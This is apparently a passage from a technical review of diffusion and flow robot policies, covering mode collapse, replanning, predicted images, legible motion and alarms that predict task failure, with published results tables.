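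| Task | Favoured mode, random pairing | Favoured mode, matched pairing | Score, random pairing | Score, matched pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stacking blocks | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Placing bread | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

(The Push-T score is the share of the target that the block covers, and the others are success rates. The humanoid results come from one trained policy per task and method.)

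A policy can regain a mode and still perform it poorly. In a task with four ways to rotate an object, random pairing eliminated one of them. Matched pairing restored it, but the robot succeeded in only 40% of the runs in which it tried that way. A cluster of plans therefore shows that the policy will attempt something, but is little evidence of whether the attempt will work.

Matched pairing also changes how to read an early draft. After matched training, left-going plans tend to start from noise that resembles them, so the estimate can lean towards the correct side from the first step instead of starting at the scene's average.

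### Forks that last only a moment

In some tasks, ordinary training keeps the modes. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, ran a standard flow policy 100 times on a navigation task with four passages, and it took the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. Ma and colleagues found a similarly even spread in the navigation task described earlier. Shifting the starting noise in that task changed which route the robot took, so small differences in the observations cannot account for all of the variety.

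Jia and colleagues emphasise that such choices arise only at certain points. At a junction, several routes are open, but inside a narrow passage there is only one sensible way to go. Their policy learns a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for each dimension of movement and starts denoising from a mixture:

$$x_0 = (1-w)\,a_{\text{past}} + w\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_{\text{past}}$ is the robot's recent movement and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Training keeps $w$ high where demonstrations with similar pasts have varied futures, and lets it fall elsewhere. Resampling this policy in a passage will give nearly identical plans, because the policy adds hardly any noise there. At a junction, the same policy can produce several clusters of plans.

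The result of a test therefore depends on when the plans are drawn. Thirty-two plans drawn after the arm has moved to the left of the box will probably all go left, even if the policy was evenly split half a second earlier. To find the point where the plans split, an experimenter has to resample throughout the run.

Standard flow policies can lose this variety too. On physical robots, Jia and colleagues saw them drift towards one mode when there were few demonstrations or when training went on too long. Variety also fell when the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards closeness to the demonstrated plan. With that term, 10, 36, 40 and 4 runs went through the four passages, so few went through the outer two.

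### How much the data can explain

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the sparse-data explanation directly. In an artificial task, each observation allowed four separate ranges of valid action. Every training set had 1,000 recorded actions, but the number of actions per observation was 1, 10 or 100.

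The networks largely memorised their data. A network that does this can reproduce only the modes recorded for an observation. If four modes are equally common, $k$ recordings capture

$$4\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k\right)$$

of them on average, which is one mode for a single recording and about 3.8 for ten. The experiment matched this pattern. With one action per observation, the policy kept to a single mode. With 100, it used all four about equally.

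When the researchers drew 100 plans instead of 10, the one-action policy reached hardly any more of the lost modes. With a larger dataset of 100,000 recordings, still only one per observation, the policy recovered the full variety because it had started to generalise between neighbouring observations instead of memorising each one.

Chew Chia and colleagues had a planning program demonstrate how to unload boxes from a simulated truck. At some moments, they asked it for ten plans from the same position. At one test position, a policy trained on these plans produced three of the four possible grasps in ten tries, while a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations chose the same grasp every time. Both training sets were the same size, but the one with repeated plans took about 30 times as much computation to collect.

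These results help explain much of the evidence. Pan and colleagues found single clusters in benchmarks where the demonstrations rarely conflict at the same observation. The navigation tasks have simple observations and repeated junctions, which make it easier for a network to learn that one place allows several routes. The ten Push-T copies don't fit this pattern, because they lost a direction even though their data included at least 174 plans for one observation. Recording a choice many times is evidently not always enough, and the pairing of plans with noise also matters. The tasks and training schedules differ too much to show which factor matters more.

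It is unclear how far this applies to the large vision-language-action models, which train on far more data but also on far more varied scenes. At least some of them can produce distinct plans for the same scene, since Rao and colleagues saw π0.5's plans for a grasp separate according to when the gripper would close.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Plans can also vary because the training data leaves it unclear what to do. If the demonstrators went left and right equally often, the variation reflects ambiguity in the data, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not remove it. If the policy was trained on nothing like the scene, the variation reflects a gap in the data, which new demonstrations could help fill.

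Resampling one network can't separate the two, but comparing several trained copies can help. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, start from a standard formula. The ignorance is the entropy of all the copies' plans pooled together, minus the average entropy of each copy's own plans. For two copies that each produce 32 plans, it gives:

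| Copy A, left / right | Copy B, left / right | Pooled entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 32 / 0 | 0 / 32 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 32 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, all the copies show both sides as possible. In the second, each copy looks certain on its own, so the problem is visible only when the copies are compared.

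For whole plans, the researchers compare velocities instead of counting groups. They prove that the difference between two ideal flow models, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v^1(x_s,s) - v^2(x_s,s)\big\|^2\,ds$$

where the average is over intermediate samples from the first model. Their method, velocity-field disagreement, gives both copies the same unfinished plan and measures how differently they would continue it. The difference in velocity is the difference between the two clean-action estimates divided by the remaining time. In practice, the researchers fine-tuned one pretrained model twice on the same data in different orders.

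They compared this measure, disagreement, with action-chunk entropy on ten long household tasks in LIBERO, using three large policies. For each task, they measured uncertainty in the opening scene and checked whether the more uncertain tasks had lower success rates. Disagreement scored 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for the three policies, where 1 is a perfect match. Action-chunk entropy scored 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29. The negative score means the third policy tended to do better on tasks where its plans varied more, which would make sense if some of the variety came from having several workable options.

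When the researchers gradually worsened the wording of the instructions, disagreement among the plans also rose more steadily than the other measures they tried. So disagreement responds to confusion about the instruction as well as to an unfamiliar scene.

But copies can disagree even when they have had plenty of training on a scene. The ten Push-T copies were trained on many examples of theirs, and they favoured different directions only because each had stopped producing one of them during training. Two such copies would fall in the second row of the table. Copies can also agree and be wrong, since those that start from the same pretrained model may share its mistakes, which would put them in the third row.

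### What a single cluster can mean

A result of 32 to 0 can occur in very different situations. The policy may be committed to an outcome, such as reaching the cup on the left. It may have lost an equally good alternative, as most of the Push-T copies did. Or it may be consistently wrong, as in Gökmen and colleagues' butter scene, where all 32 draws of noise led to the wrong object.

If people took both sides in demonstrations of similar scenes and the policy takes only one, the policy has probably lost a mode. Training another copy can confirm this if the new copy favours the other side. The experimenter can detect a mistaken target by comparing the plans with the instruction, but not from the plans' entropy or number.

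A policy that loses a mode in one scene may still be able to act that way in another. In the kitchen runs, small changes in the observation produced a different order of subtasks. The experimenter can move the arm slightly to the right of centre, or block the left side, and draw 32 new plans. If they all go right and still lead to the cup, the policy had a usable alternative that resampling the original scene did not reveal. If the plans still run into the blocked side, the policy may have no alternative, or the obstacle may be too unfamiliar for it to respond to. The experimenter can test which explanation is right by using an obstacle that appears in the demonstrations.

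## How far ahead a plan speaks when the robot keeps replanning

A policy can produce 32 plans that all take the arm past the box on the left, and the arm can still pass on the right. This can happen because the robot executes only part of each plan before the policy generates another from new noise and new camera images.

The new images also differ from what the old plan assumed, because no robot executes a plan perfectly. *GreenWAM* (2026), which describes a world-action model for many kinds of robot, tests the effect of small errors by replaying expert movements in simulation with random errors in the joint angles. With errors of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, 80% of trials succeeded, but only 30% did when the errors were twice as large. A policy that observes again can correct such errors, but each correction is a whole new plan, which may also change sides.

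### How a forecast fades

Suppose the first plan goes left, and let $r_i$ be the probability that the $i$-th replan keeps the side the arm is currently on. If that probability is the same for both sides, the arm ends on the first plan's side with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\prod_i (2r_i-1)\Big)$$

With $r_i = 0.9$ at every replan, this gives:

| Replans | Arm has never changed side | Arm is on the first plan's side |
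|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% |

The last column is higher because some runs switch and then switch back. After ten replans, the first plan is barely a better guide than a coin toss, even for an observer who forecasts each plan perfectly.

The constant 0.9 only suits an arm that stays in front of the box. Once the arm has moved far enough left, the box blocks the way to the right. Suppose the first three replans keep the previous plan's side with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and all later ones keep it with certainty. The arm then ends on the first plan's side 85% of the time, however many replans follow. But if the arm drifts back to a point where a new plan is equally likely to go either way, that replan has $r_i = 0.5$, the product becomes zero, and the first plan no longer helps predict the side where the arm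 ends.

An experimenter can estimate each $r_i$ by resampling at every replanning point and measuring the fraction of plans that keep the current side. The engineer chooses how often the robot replans. Suppose the robot runs at 50 commands a second and the arm needs 1.5 seconds to draw level with the box. Executing 25 commands at a time means two replans on the way, and executing five at a time means 14. If each $r_i$ is 0.9, the first plan would predict the side correctly 82% of the time with two replans and 52% with 14.

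### Executing more or less of each plan

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested how this choice affects success. They trained diffusion policies to plan 15 actions from the two most recent observations, then had the robot execute between 1 and 15 of those actions before replanning. DVAC adjusts this number from plan to plan, but they kept it fixed throughout each test.

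Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often in all four simulated tasks when they carried out an intermediate number of actions before replanning. In a task where the robot inserts a table leg, the best number was six. Policies that replanned after every action often failed to commit to one course of action. One pushed a T-shaped block to the right, then moved around it to push it upwards, then went back, until time ran out. Another was heading for a light switch when it turned towards a stove knob and collided with it.

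Zeng and colleagues attribute this to what the policy cannot observe. A person who pauses before a grasp knows how long the pause has lasted and what comes next, but the policy sees two camera frames that look the same whether the pause has just begun or is about to end. The policy can therefore start the same pause again each time it replans, but executing more of each plan before replanning gets the robot past it.

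To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the human demonstrators with programmed ones that acted only on information the policy also received. Executing a single action before replanning then worked best in all four tasks, and success fell almost steadily as the number of actions rose. When they gave the programmed demonstrator for the table leg task hidden habits, such as delays of up to 16 timesteps and repeated attempts at alignment, the middle values worked best again.

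A common alternative explanation is that replanning more often gives small errors more chances to build up. This mattered when data was scarce. With only 100 programmed demonstrations, executing four actions before replanning was best even without hidden habits, but the advantage disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations. Training on corrections of the robot's own mistakes barely changed the best number of actions to execute.

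If missing history is the problem, supplying it should help. Zeng and colleagues did this on two physical tasks, with 20 trials for each setting:

| Task | Observations received | 2 actions executed | 4 executed | 8 executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping out a single pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Tipping out a single pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Sliding paper into a small bag | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
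| Sliding paper into a small bag | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error for each figure, but in both tasks the robot did best executing eight actions per plan when it had little history and two when it had more.

These results make it hard to treat the end of an action chunk as a commitment. When a policy with two observations generates its next plan, it receives nothing from the unexecuted part of its last plan. The robot stays on course mostly because it executes many actions without using new observations. A robot that executes eight commands towards a cup will complete them even if someone moves the cup after the first, so completing them is not evidence of an aim. A policy with eight observations can at least detect that it has been moving left and continue. An experimenter could test for that kind of commitment by altering the recorded history while leaving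 the current image unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues discuss but did not test switching that arises when demonstrators make different choices in the same scene, which may be what happened in front of the box. Their programmed demonstrators instead varied what the policy could observe.

### A sketch of the rest of the task

Some policies generate a longer plan alongside the actions. In *Proprioceptive Sketches as Long-Horizon Intent for Generative Action Policies*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to predict the path the robot's joints will follow until the task is finished. They call this path a proprioceptive sketch, after proprioception, the sense of one's own body position.

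The sketch leaves out timing. It describes the joint angles $q$ as a function of $\phi$, the fraction of the remaining path already covered:

$$q(\phi) = q_{\text{now}} + \sum_{m} B_m(\phi)\, z_m$$

The $B_m$ are fixed smooth curves, and the $z_m$ are the numbers that the policy generates. A demonstrator who pauses halfway produces the same sketch as one who doesn't, which removes one of the hidden habits that caused problems for the policies in the open-loop study. The sketch is also compact: in a task where two arms pass a loaf of bread around a barrier, it has 11 free points for each of 12 joints, or 132 numbers, while listing the joint angles at every timestep of a typical run would take about 3,000.

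The sketch and a chunk of 16 actions both start as noise, and one network denoises them together. The part of the network that handles the actions can read the sketch, but the part that handles the sketch can't read the actions. The sketch is denoised slightly ahead of the actions. When the actions are at $s = 0.5$, the sketch is at $s = 0.625$, so the network uses a clearer version of the path to denoise the actions. The robot then executes eight actions, which take one second, and discards the remaining actions and the sketch. In a 40-second task it produces around 40 sketches, each from new noise.

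On four two-armed tasks, the robot succeeded in 60 of 80 trials with this policy and in 38 of 80 with an ordinary diffusion policy. Part of the benefit probably comes from learning to predict the path, whether or not the actions depend on that prediction. In Push-T, a policy without a sketch of the path covered 69% of the target on average. Adding a sketch raised this to 75% even when the actions could not depend on it, and letting them depend on it raised coverage to 79%. These averages come from one training run per version, and scores within a run varied by 2 to 7 points, so the gain from 75% to 79% is especially uncertain.

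Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether the actions depend on the sketch. For one recorded moment in the bread task, they kept the observation and the actions' starting noise fixed. At every denoising step they replaced the unfinished sketch with one from another run of the network. They then measured how much this changed the left gripper's planned position at the eighth action, the last one the robot would execute.

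| Change | Typical shift of the gripper |
|---|---|
| Another sketch with the same route | 1.5 mm |
| A sketch with a route on the other side of the barrier | 10.5 mm |
| Same sketch, new noise for the actions | 8.5 mm |

Sketches that passed behind the barrier moved the planned gripper position backwards, so the actions respond to the route in the sketch and not just to disturbance. But the new noise had almost as large an effect as the new route. The test also covers only one moment, and the robot did not move. At the next replan the policy would have generated a new sketch, perhaps with the old route. Testing whether the robot follows its sketches would require replacing them during a run and checking which side of the barrier the bread passes.

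### Predicted images

A sketch of the joints shows where the robot's arms will go, but not what will happen to the bread. A world-action model's predicted images can show both, though they usually extend no further ahead than the action chunk, which is 16 actions in GreenWAM.

The GreenWAM paper compares the policy's predicted images with what the camera recorded after each chunk. In 19 of the 20 failures reviewed from familiar simulated scenes, the images matched what happened, including the failure. They showed a block that the gripper never released, or blocks stacked in the wrong order, so an observer could have seen the failure in the images before it happened. In scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, 13 of 20 failures came from the way the policy processed the changed scene. Either the images did not match what happened, or the robot grasped the wrong object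 and the images showed it doing so.

The accurate images of failure also show that a predicted image forecasts consequences, which may differ from a goal. If the image shows the block still stuck in the gripper, the policy was not necessarily aiming to keep it there. In Ward and colleagues' terms, the stuck block could be a side effect.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports a similar match on physical robots. A model called DreamZero generated a video in which the robot picked up the bread before opening the oven. The robot did the same and got stuck at the oven door with the bread in its gripper. The robot may have been following the video, but the same network generates both the video and the actions from the same observation, so a mistake earlier in the computation could also have produced both errors.

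*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the images matter by removing them. It compares versions of one model on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The version that generated no images at run time succeeded in 91.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for the two versions that did. Removing video prediction from training lowered success to 83.8%. In these tasks, the model benefited from learning to predict images but didn't need to generate them at run time.

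The result changes in unfamiliar settings. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) trained policies with and without predicted images on a large collection of real robot recordings, then tested them on new tasks in new surroundings. In simulation, the policy with predicted images succeeded in 96.7% of trials and the one without in 9.2%. On a physical robot, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. The policy without predicted images sometimes handled unrelated objects, or gave up on the right object after missing a grasp.

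Kapoor and colleagues built a third policy that draws starting noise for the video model, runs that model once and passes its internal activations to the action network. Its success rate was close to the full version's, with about a sixth of the delay. The noise selects one possible future and the actions depend on it, but the policy never produces an image of that future that anyone could look at.

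Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, altered the predicted future while the policy was generating it. Mixing in noise at up to half strength changed the actions by less than 1% and made no substantial difference to success. In familiar scenes, swapping the order of the two predicted future frames changed the actions by about 2.4% and lowered success by 6 to 11 points. In altered scenes, the swap changed the actions by 13% to 14% and lowered success by 24 to 32 points.

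Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely more on the order of events than on the exact content of the images. The swap shows that the predicted future affects the actions, but the finding about content is less certain. These networks receive partly noisy futures at every denoising step and learn to work with them, so they may filter out the extra noise. A clean image of the robot reaching for a different cup would be a harder test.

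How far ahead the predicted images matter seems to depend on the stage of the task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separately disturbed the near, middle and distant parts of the predicted future on a physical robot. Disturbing the middle and distant parts did the most harm while the robot was searching for or approaching an object, whereas the nearest part mattered most during grasping and placing.

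Both studies measured how much an altered prediction changed the actions or reduced success. Neither gave the policy a coherent picture of another outcome and checked whether the robot produced that outcome. π0.7, a successor to π0.5, would suit such a test. According to *π0.7* (2026), a separate image generator draws the desired scene a short time ahead, and the policy takes the picture as input. The pictures improve how well the robot follows instructions, which suggests that the policy uses them. An experimenter could leave the instruction unchanged, give the policy a picture with the wrong cup in the gripper, and check whether the robot picks up that cup.

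Researchers can still check how well predicted images, planned actions and actual events agree without altering anything. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a method that works out the robot's movement from the predicted images and compares it with the planned actions. The paper notes that the two can agree and still both be wrong about what will happen. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) compare the predicted images with what the camera records after the robot has executed the plan. The match was usually closer in successful runs, but in some tasks it was closer in failed ones. In those failed runs the robot had often stalled, which made the scene easy to predict because nothing was moving.

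A robot can also decide when to replan by checking its plan against the camera, instead of following a fixed schedule. In *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot continued with a plan for as long as events stayed close to the predicted images. Across six tasks, this cut calls to the policy by 74% compared with a fixed schedule, and average success rose by 9%. So a plan can remain a good forecast for much longer than a fixed schedule allows, provided that the robot keeps checking it against the camera.

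### Motion that is easy to read

People near a robot usually have no access to sketches or predicted images and have to judge from its movement. Roboticists call a movement legible if an observer can tell early on which goal the robot is heading for. The standard measure, which Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced in 2013, averages the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal $g^*$ over the course of the movement:

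$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \text{movement up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger at the start, so early clues count for more. Here $t$ is physical time, not denoising time.

Suppose two cups stand side by side and the arm reaches for the left one. If the arm takes a straight path, an observer might give the left cup a probability of 50%, 60% and 90% in the first, second and last third of the movement. If the path swings out to the left at the start, the probabilities might be 70%, 90% and 100%. Averaged with weights of 3, 2 and 1, they give the straight path a score of 0.60 and the curved one 0.82. The straight path is more predictable, meaning that it is the one an observer who already knew the goal would expect, but it reveals the goal later.

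*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) makes legibility adjustable. A first diffusion model takes the goal and a score between −1 and 1, and generates a path. A score of 1 gives the path that makes the goal as clear as possible, 0 gives the most predictable path, and −1 gives a path that leaves the goal ambiguous to an observer. A second diffusion model turns the path into motor commands. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the movements changed smoothly with the score. At a score of 1, the robot reached its goal every time, and its movements were about as legible as those from an earlier method that produces only the clearest motion.

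The observer in these experiments was a formula that rates each goal by how close the arm is to it. No people took part, and real observers also use speed, gaze and what they know about the task.

Legible motion isn't necessarily an accurate guide to what the policy computes. Shi and colleagues' robot has the same goal at every setting of the score, yet at one end of the scale an observer identifies that goal almost at once, and at the other the observer may favour the wrong block for much of the movement. Anyone can check the observer's guess in their system because the goal is an input, but an ordinary robot policy provides no such record of its goal.

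An observer can also infer a goal from a movement that has another cause. Lee and colleagues measured a constant push from the starting noise, which could make the arm swing out to the left early, just as a legible reach for the left cup would. A memorised reach towards the left cup's usual place would look equally clear.

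## How well plan signals predict failure

Predictions of whether a robot will complete its task are easier to check than predictions of which cup its arm is heading for, because researchers record task success in almost every robot experiment. Several groups have built alarms that try to predict success or failure from the policy's plans while the robot is still moving. Their results are the best measurements so far of how well early readings of these plans predict final behaviour.

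### The parts of an alarm

An alarm begins with a score for each plan. The score might be accel, which measures how much the denoising path bends, or the entropy of many resampled plans. One high score means little, because successful runs have awkward moments too, so the alarm has to combine scores over time. Rao and colleagues use a cumulative sum:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

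Here $z_t$ is the latest score, $\mu_0$ is the average score in successful runs, and $k$ is an allowance equal to a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes a threshold.

Suppose scores in successful runs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that $k$ is 0.05. A score of 1.4 raises the sum to 0.35, and three scores of 0.9 then bring it back to zero. But scores of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5 in a row raise it to 1.25, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 1.2.

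To choose the threshold, Rao and colleagues take 50 successful runs, find the highest sum in each, and use the 46th smallest of those values. A new successful run of the same kind then sets off the alarm at most 10% of the time. Fixing the false-alarm rate makes different scores comparable, since any alarm can detect more failures by going off more often. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the alarm goes off, and the lead time is the number of plans left in the run when it does.

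### Disagreement, unfamiliarity and activations

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score called STAC, which measures whether successive plans agree. If a policy plans 16 commands and executes eight before replanning, its next plan predicts the other eight again, so the two predictions can be compared. Comparing single plans could mislead, because a policy with two good routes may plan to go left once and right the next time. STAC therefore draws a batch of plans at each replan and compares the batches. The batches agree if half the plans go left both times, but if 30 of 32 go left the first time and only two do the next, the policy has changed course. STAC adds up these differences over the run.

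In one simulated task, two robots close a box. With the box's dimensions changed, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. STAC gave no alarm in 93% of those successes, while alarms that reacted to unfamiliar camera images went off in all of them.

Römer and colleagues also wanted to distinguish failures from unfamiliar scenes. Their alarm, FIPER, goes off only if the plans have high entropy and the observations are unfamiliar. To measure unfamiliarity, they freeze a network with random weights and train a second network to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network makes larger errors on new kinds of observations, so its error serves as the score. Across five tasks, FIPER detected 91% of failures but also went off in 35% of successful runs. When either score alone could set off the alarm, it went off in nearly every failed run and in 95% of successful ones.

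*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure alarm that uses the network's activations instead of its plans. A small probe, trained on runs labelled as successes or failures, scores each run from the values in the network's last layer. On simulated tasks the probe wasn't trained on, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring runs by the variance of ten resampled plans reached 71%. On a physical robot, no method exceeded 64% on new tasks.

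### Nine settings compared

In July 2026, Rao and colleagues published a comparison of these scores at a target false-alarm rate of 10%. It covers four policies in two simulated collections, LIBERO and RoboCasa, plus the two-armed physical robot that sorts medical supplies. Apart from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the policies were SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, and VLA-JEPA, which includes a component that predicts how the scene will change. These are the detection rates:

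| Policy and tasks | accel | SAFE | Plan entropy | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| VLA-JEPA, LIBERO | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| SmolVLA, RoboCasa | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| GR00T N1.7, RoboCasa | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
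| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| π0.5, physical robot | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

FIPER averaged 0.57, so adding unfamiliarity to plan entropy did not help here.

accel has the highest average, but its lead over SAFE comes entirely from the physical robot. Over the eight simulated settings, SAFE averages 0.67 and accel 0.66. In simulation, SAFE trained on 16 successes and 16 failures. On the robot it had three of each, and its detection rate varied widely between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.19. accel needs no training runs at all, only successful ones to set the threshold. The ranking therefore suits someone who has just installed a robot and has hardly any labelled failures. Someone with hundreds of them might see a different order.

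More runs may not be enough, though. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a similar drop from simulation to a physical robot, where the monitors were trained on at most 14 failures per task. Cutting the simulated data to the same number of runs did not reproduce the drop. On the robot, an operator also stopped failing attempts early, which left only about two seconds of failure to learn from, whereas in simulation about 65% of the frames in a failed run came after the failure had begun. Too few runs also can't explain SAFE's 0.23 on GR00T N1.7 in RoboCasa, which came with the full set of 32 training runs.

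STAC scored 0.06 in that setting because π0.5 executed its whole plan before replanning, so successive plans had no commands in common to compare. Excluding that setting, STAC averages 0.64 and accel 0.72.

accel's 0.94 on the physical robot is less of a forecast than it looks. The researchers caused the failures. In some runs they moved things in the workspace, pulled away the target tray or covered a wrist camera, and in others they placed the supplies in positions absent from the demonstrations. Nothing in the first plan of a run could reveal that someone was about to take the tray. The alarm also ignores the first three plans of each robot run, because accel is often high then even when the run goes well. At the second plan, it was above its normal range in 89% of successful runs.

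Lead times have a similar problem. In simulation, accel's median lead was 18 to 34 plans, depending on the setting, and the other methods were mostly close to it. Plan entropy reached 41 in one setting, but it detected a quarter of the failures there, and the median leaves out the ones it missed. Lead time is counted to the end of the episode, which in a failed run is usually the time limit. In one such run, the robot dropped a pitcher at around the 21st plan, accel rose sharply, and the alarm went off several plans later. The rest of the episode still counts as lead time. Agia and colleagues state that STAC is meant to detect failures as they happen, not before.

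### Waiting as a strategy

Simulated runs usually stop when the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. An alarm can therefore score well just by going off late in a run. *SAFE* warns that in LIBERO, counting elapsed steps would separate failures from successes perfectly, and for its tests it cuts all runs of a task to the length of the shortest.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how far this affects published results. They applied FIPER's threshold procedure to a simple clock and compared the two methods' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. They also evaluated FIPER a quarter of the way to the time limit, counting only runs still in progress. At that point a clock gives every run the same score, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

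| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, quarter mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Push-T | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.97 | 1.00 | too few runs |

In a further 816 runs with GR00T N1.7, the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965 when the researchers changed only the rule for when a run ends. But on a measure that gives more credit to earlier alarms, the clock never significantly beat FIPER and clearly lost to it on two tasks. So FIPER does get some useful information from the plans and images, but early in a run its forecast is often only slightly better than chance.

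Römer and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They found that adding up a score over the whole run, as STAC does, detects failures late and mostly by how long the run lasts, so FIPER adds up only the most recent scores.

The nine-setting comparison doesn't include a clock, but Rao and colleagues give enough detail to estimate how one would have done. In each simulated setting, between 26% and 55% of failed runs lasted longer than the longest of the 50 successful runs used to set the threshold. A clock would have detected at least those, with very few false alarms. Three results in the table are below 26%: STAC's 0.06, SAFE's 0.23 and plan entropy's 0.25. For π0.5 on LIBERO, accel's 0.85 is well above the 53% of failed runs that outlasted every calibration run. Without a clock's actual score, though, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.85 comes from bending and how much from the extra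 time in which a failing run can set off the alarm.

### What the finished plans carry

Reading the denoising path or the activations requires access to the network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, tried to do without both and used only the motor commands that the policy outputs. From each new plan they compute two numbers:

$$\mathrm{TCE} = \frac{1}{nD}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|a^{\text{old}}_i - a^{\text{new}}_i\big\|^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ACM} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{H}\big\|a^{\text{new}}_i\big\|^2}$$

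TCE is the average squared change in the $n$ commands that the old and new plans both cover, with $D$ numbers per command. It is high when a policy keeps revising its plan. ACM is the overall size of the new plan's $H$ commands, and large, abrupt corrections raise it. A small network with a memory of earlier plans combines TCE and ACM with the elapsed time. It also receives the written instruction at the start of the run.

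Huang and colleagues scored each alarm on the first quarter of every run. On tasks absent from training, ActProbe ranked a failed run above a successful one 73.8% of the time on average, 9.0 percentage points more than the best version of SAFE. On tasks seen in training, the gap was about one point. The researchers suggest that activations mix what the scene looks like with what the policy is doing, so a probe trained on them learns too much about particular scenes.

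Simply comparing successive plans predicts failure fairly well. A cut-down version of STAC, which compares each single plan with the previous one and trains no network, averaged 68% on the three sets of new tasks where it applies, compared with 64% for SAFE and 74% for ActProbe. Resampling did not improve prediction in the case that Huang and colleagues examined most closely, π0.5 in RoboCasa. When each signal was fed to the same kind of small network, the change between successive plans scored 70.5% on new tasks and the difference among resampled plans 68.2%.

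The finished commands therefore carry much of the available signal. The camera images may add little, since the policy has already used them to choose the commands. Li and colleagues tested an alarm that used the robot's state, its actions and the elapsed time, and adding a visual score improved its ranking of 1,248 runs by only 0.35 percentage points. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues compared ActProbe with accel, so it is unknown whether the unfinished plans add anything to the finished commands.

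The early scores may also be somewhat inflated. The first quarter of a failed run usually lasts longer than that of a successful one, which gives a failing run more chances to reach a high score. This applies to all the methods compared.

ActProbe depends heavily on being given the right task instruction, because the same movement can be normal in one task and a sign of trouble in another. On coffee-making tasks, it scored 82% with the right instruction, 63% with none and 40% with an instruction from an unrelated category.

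ActProbe, trained entirely in simulation with a different robot, was right in only 11 of 24 trials on a physical humanoid. The better of two trivial rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right in at least 12. SAFE was right in five trials and the simplified STAC in one. Scores that low suggest that thresholds set in simulation did not suit the new robot.

### Failures without a warning

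Rao and colleagues examined the failures that accel missed, including the run in which the robot turned on the wrong burner while accel stayed low. They attribute that error to the part of the model that interprets the images and the instruction, which runs before denoising begins.

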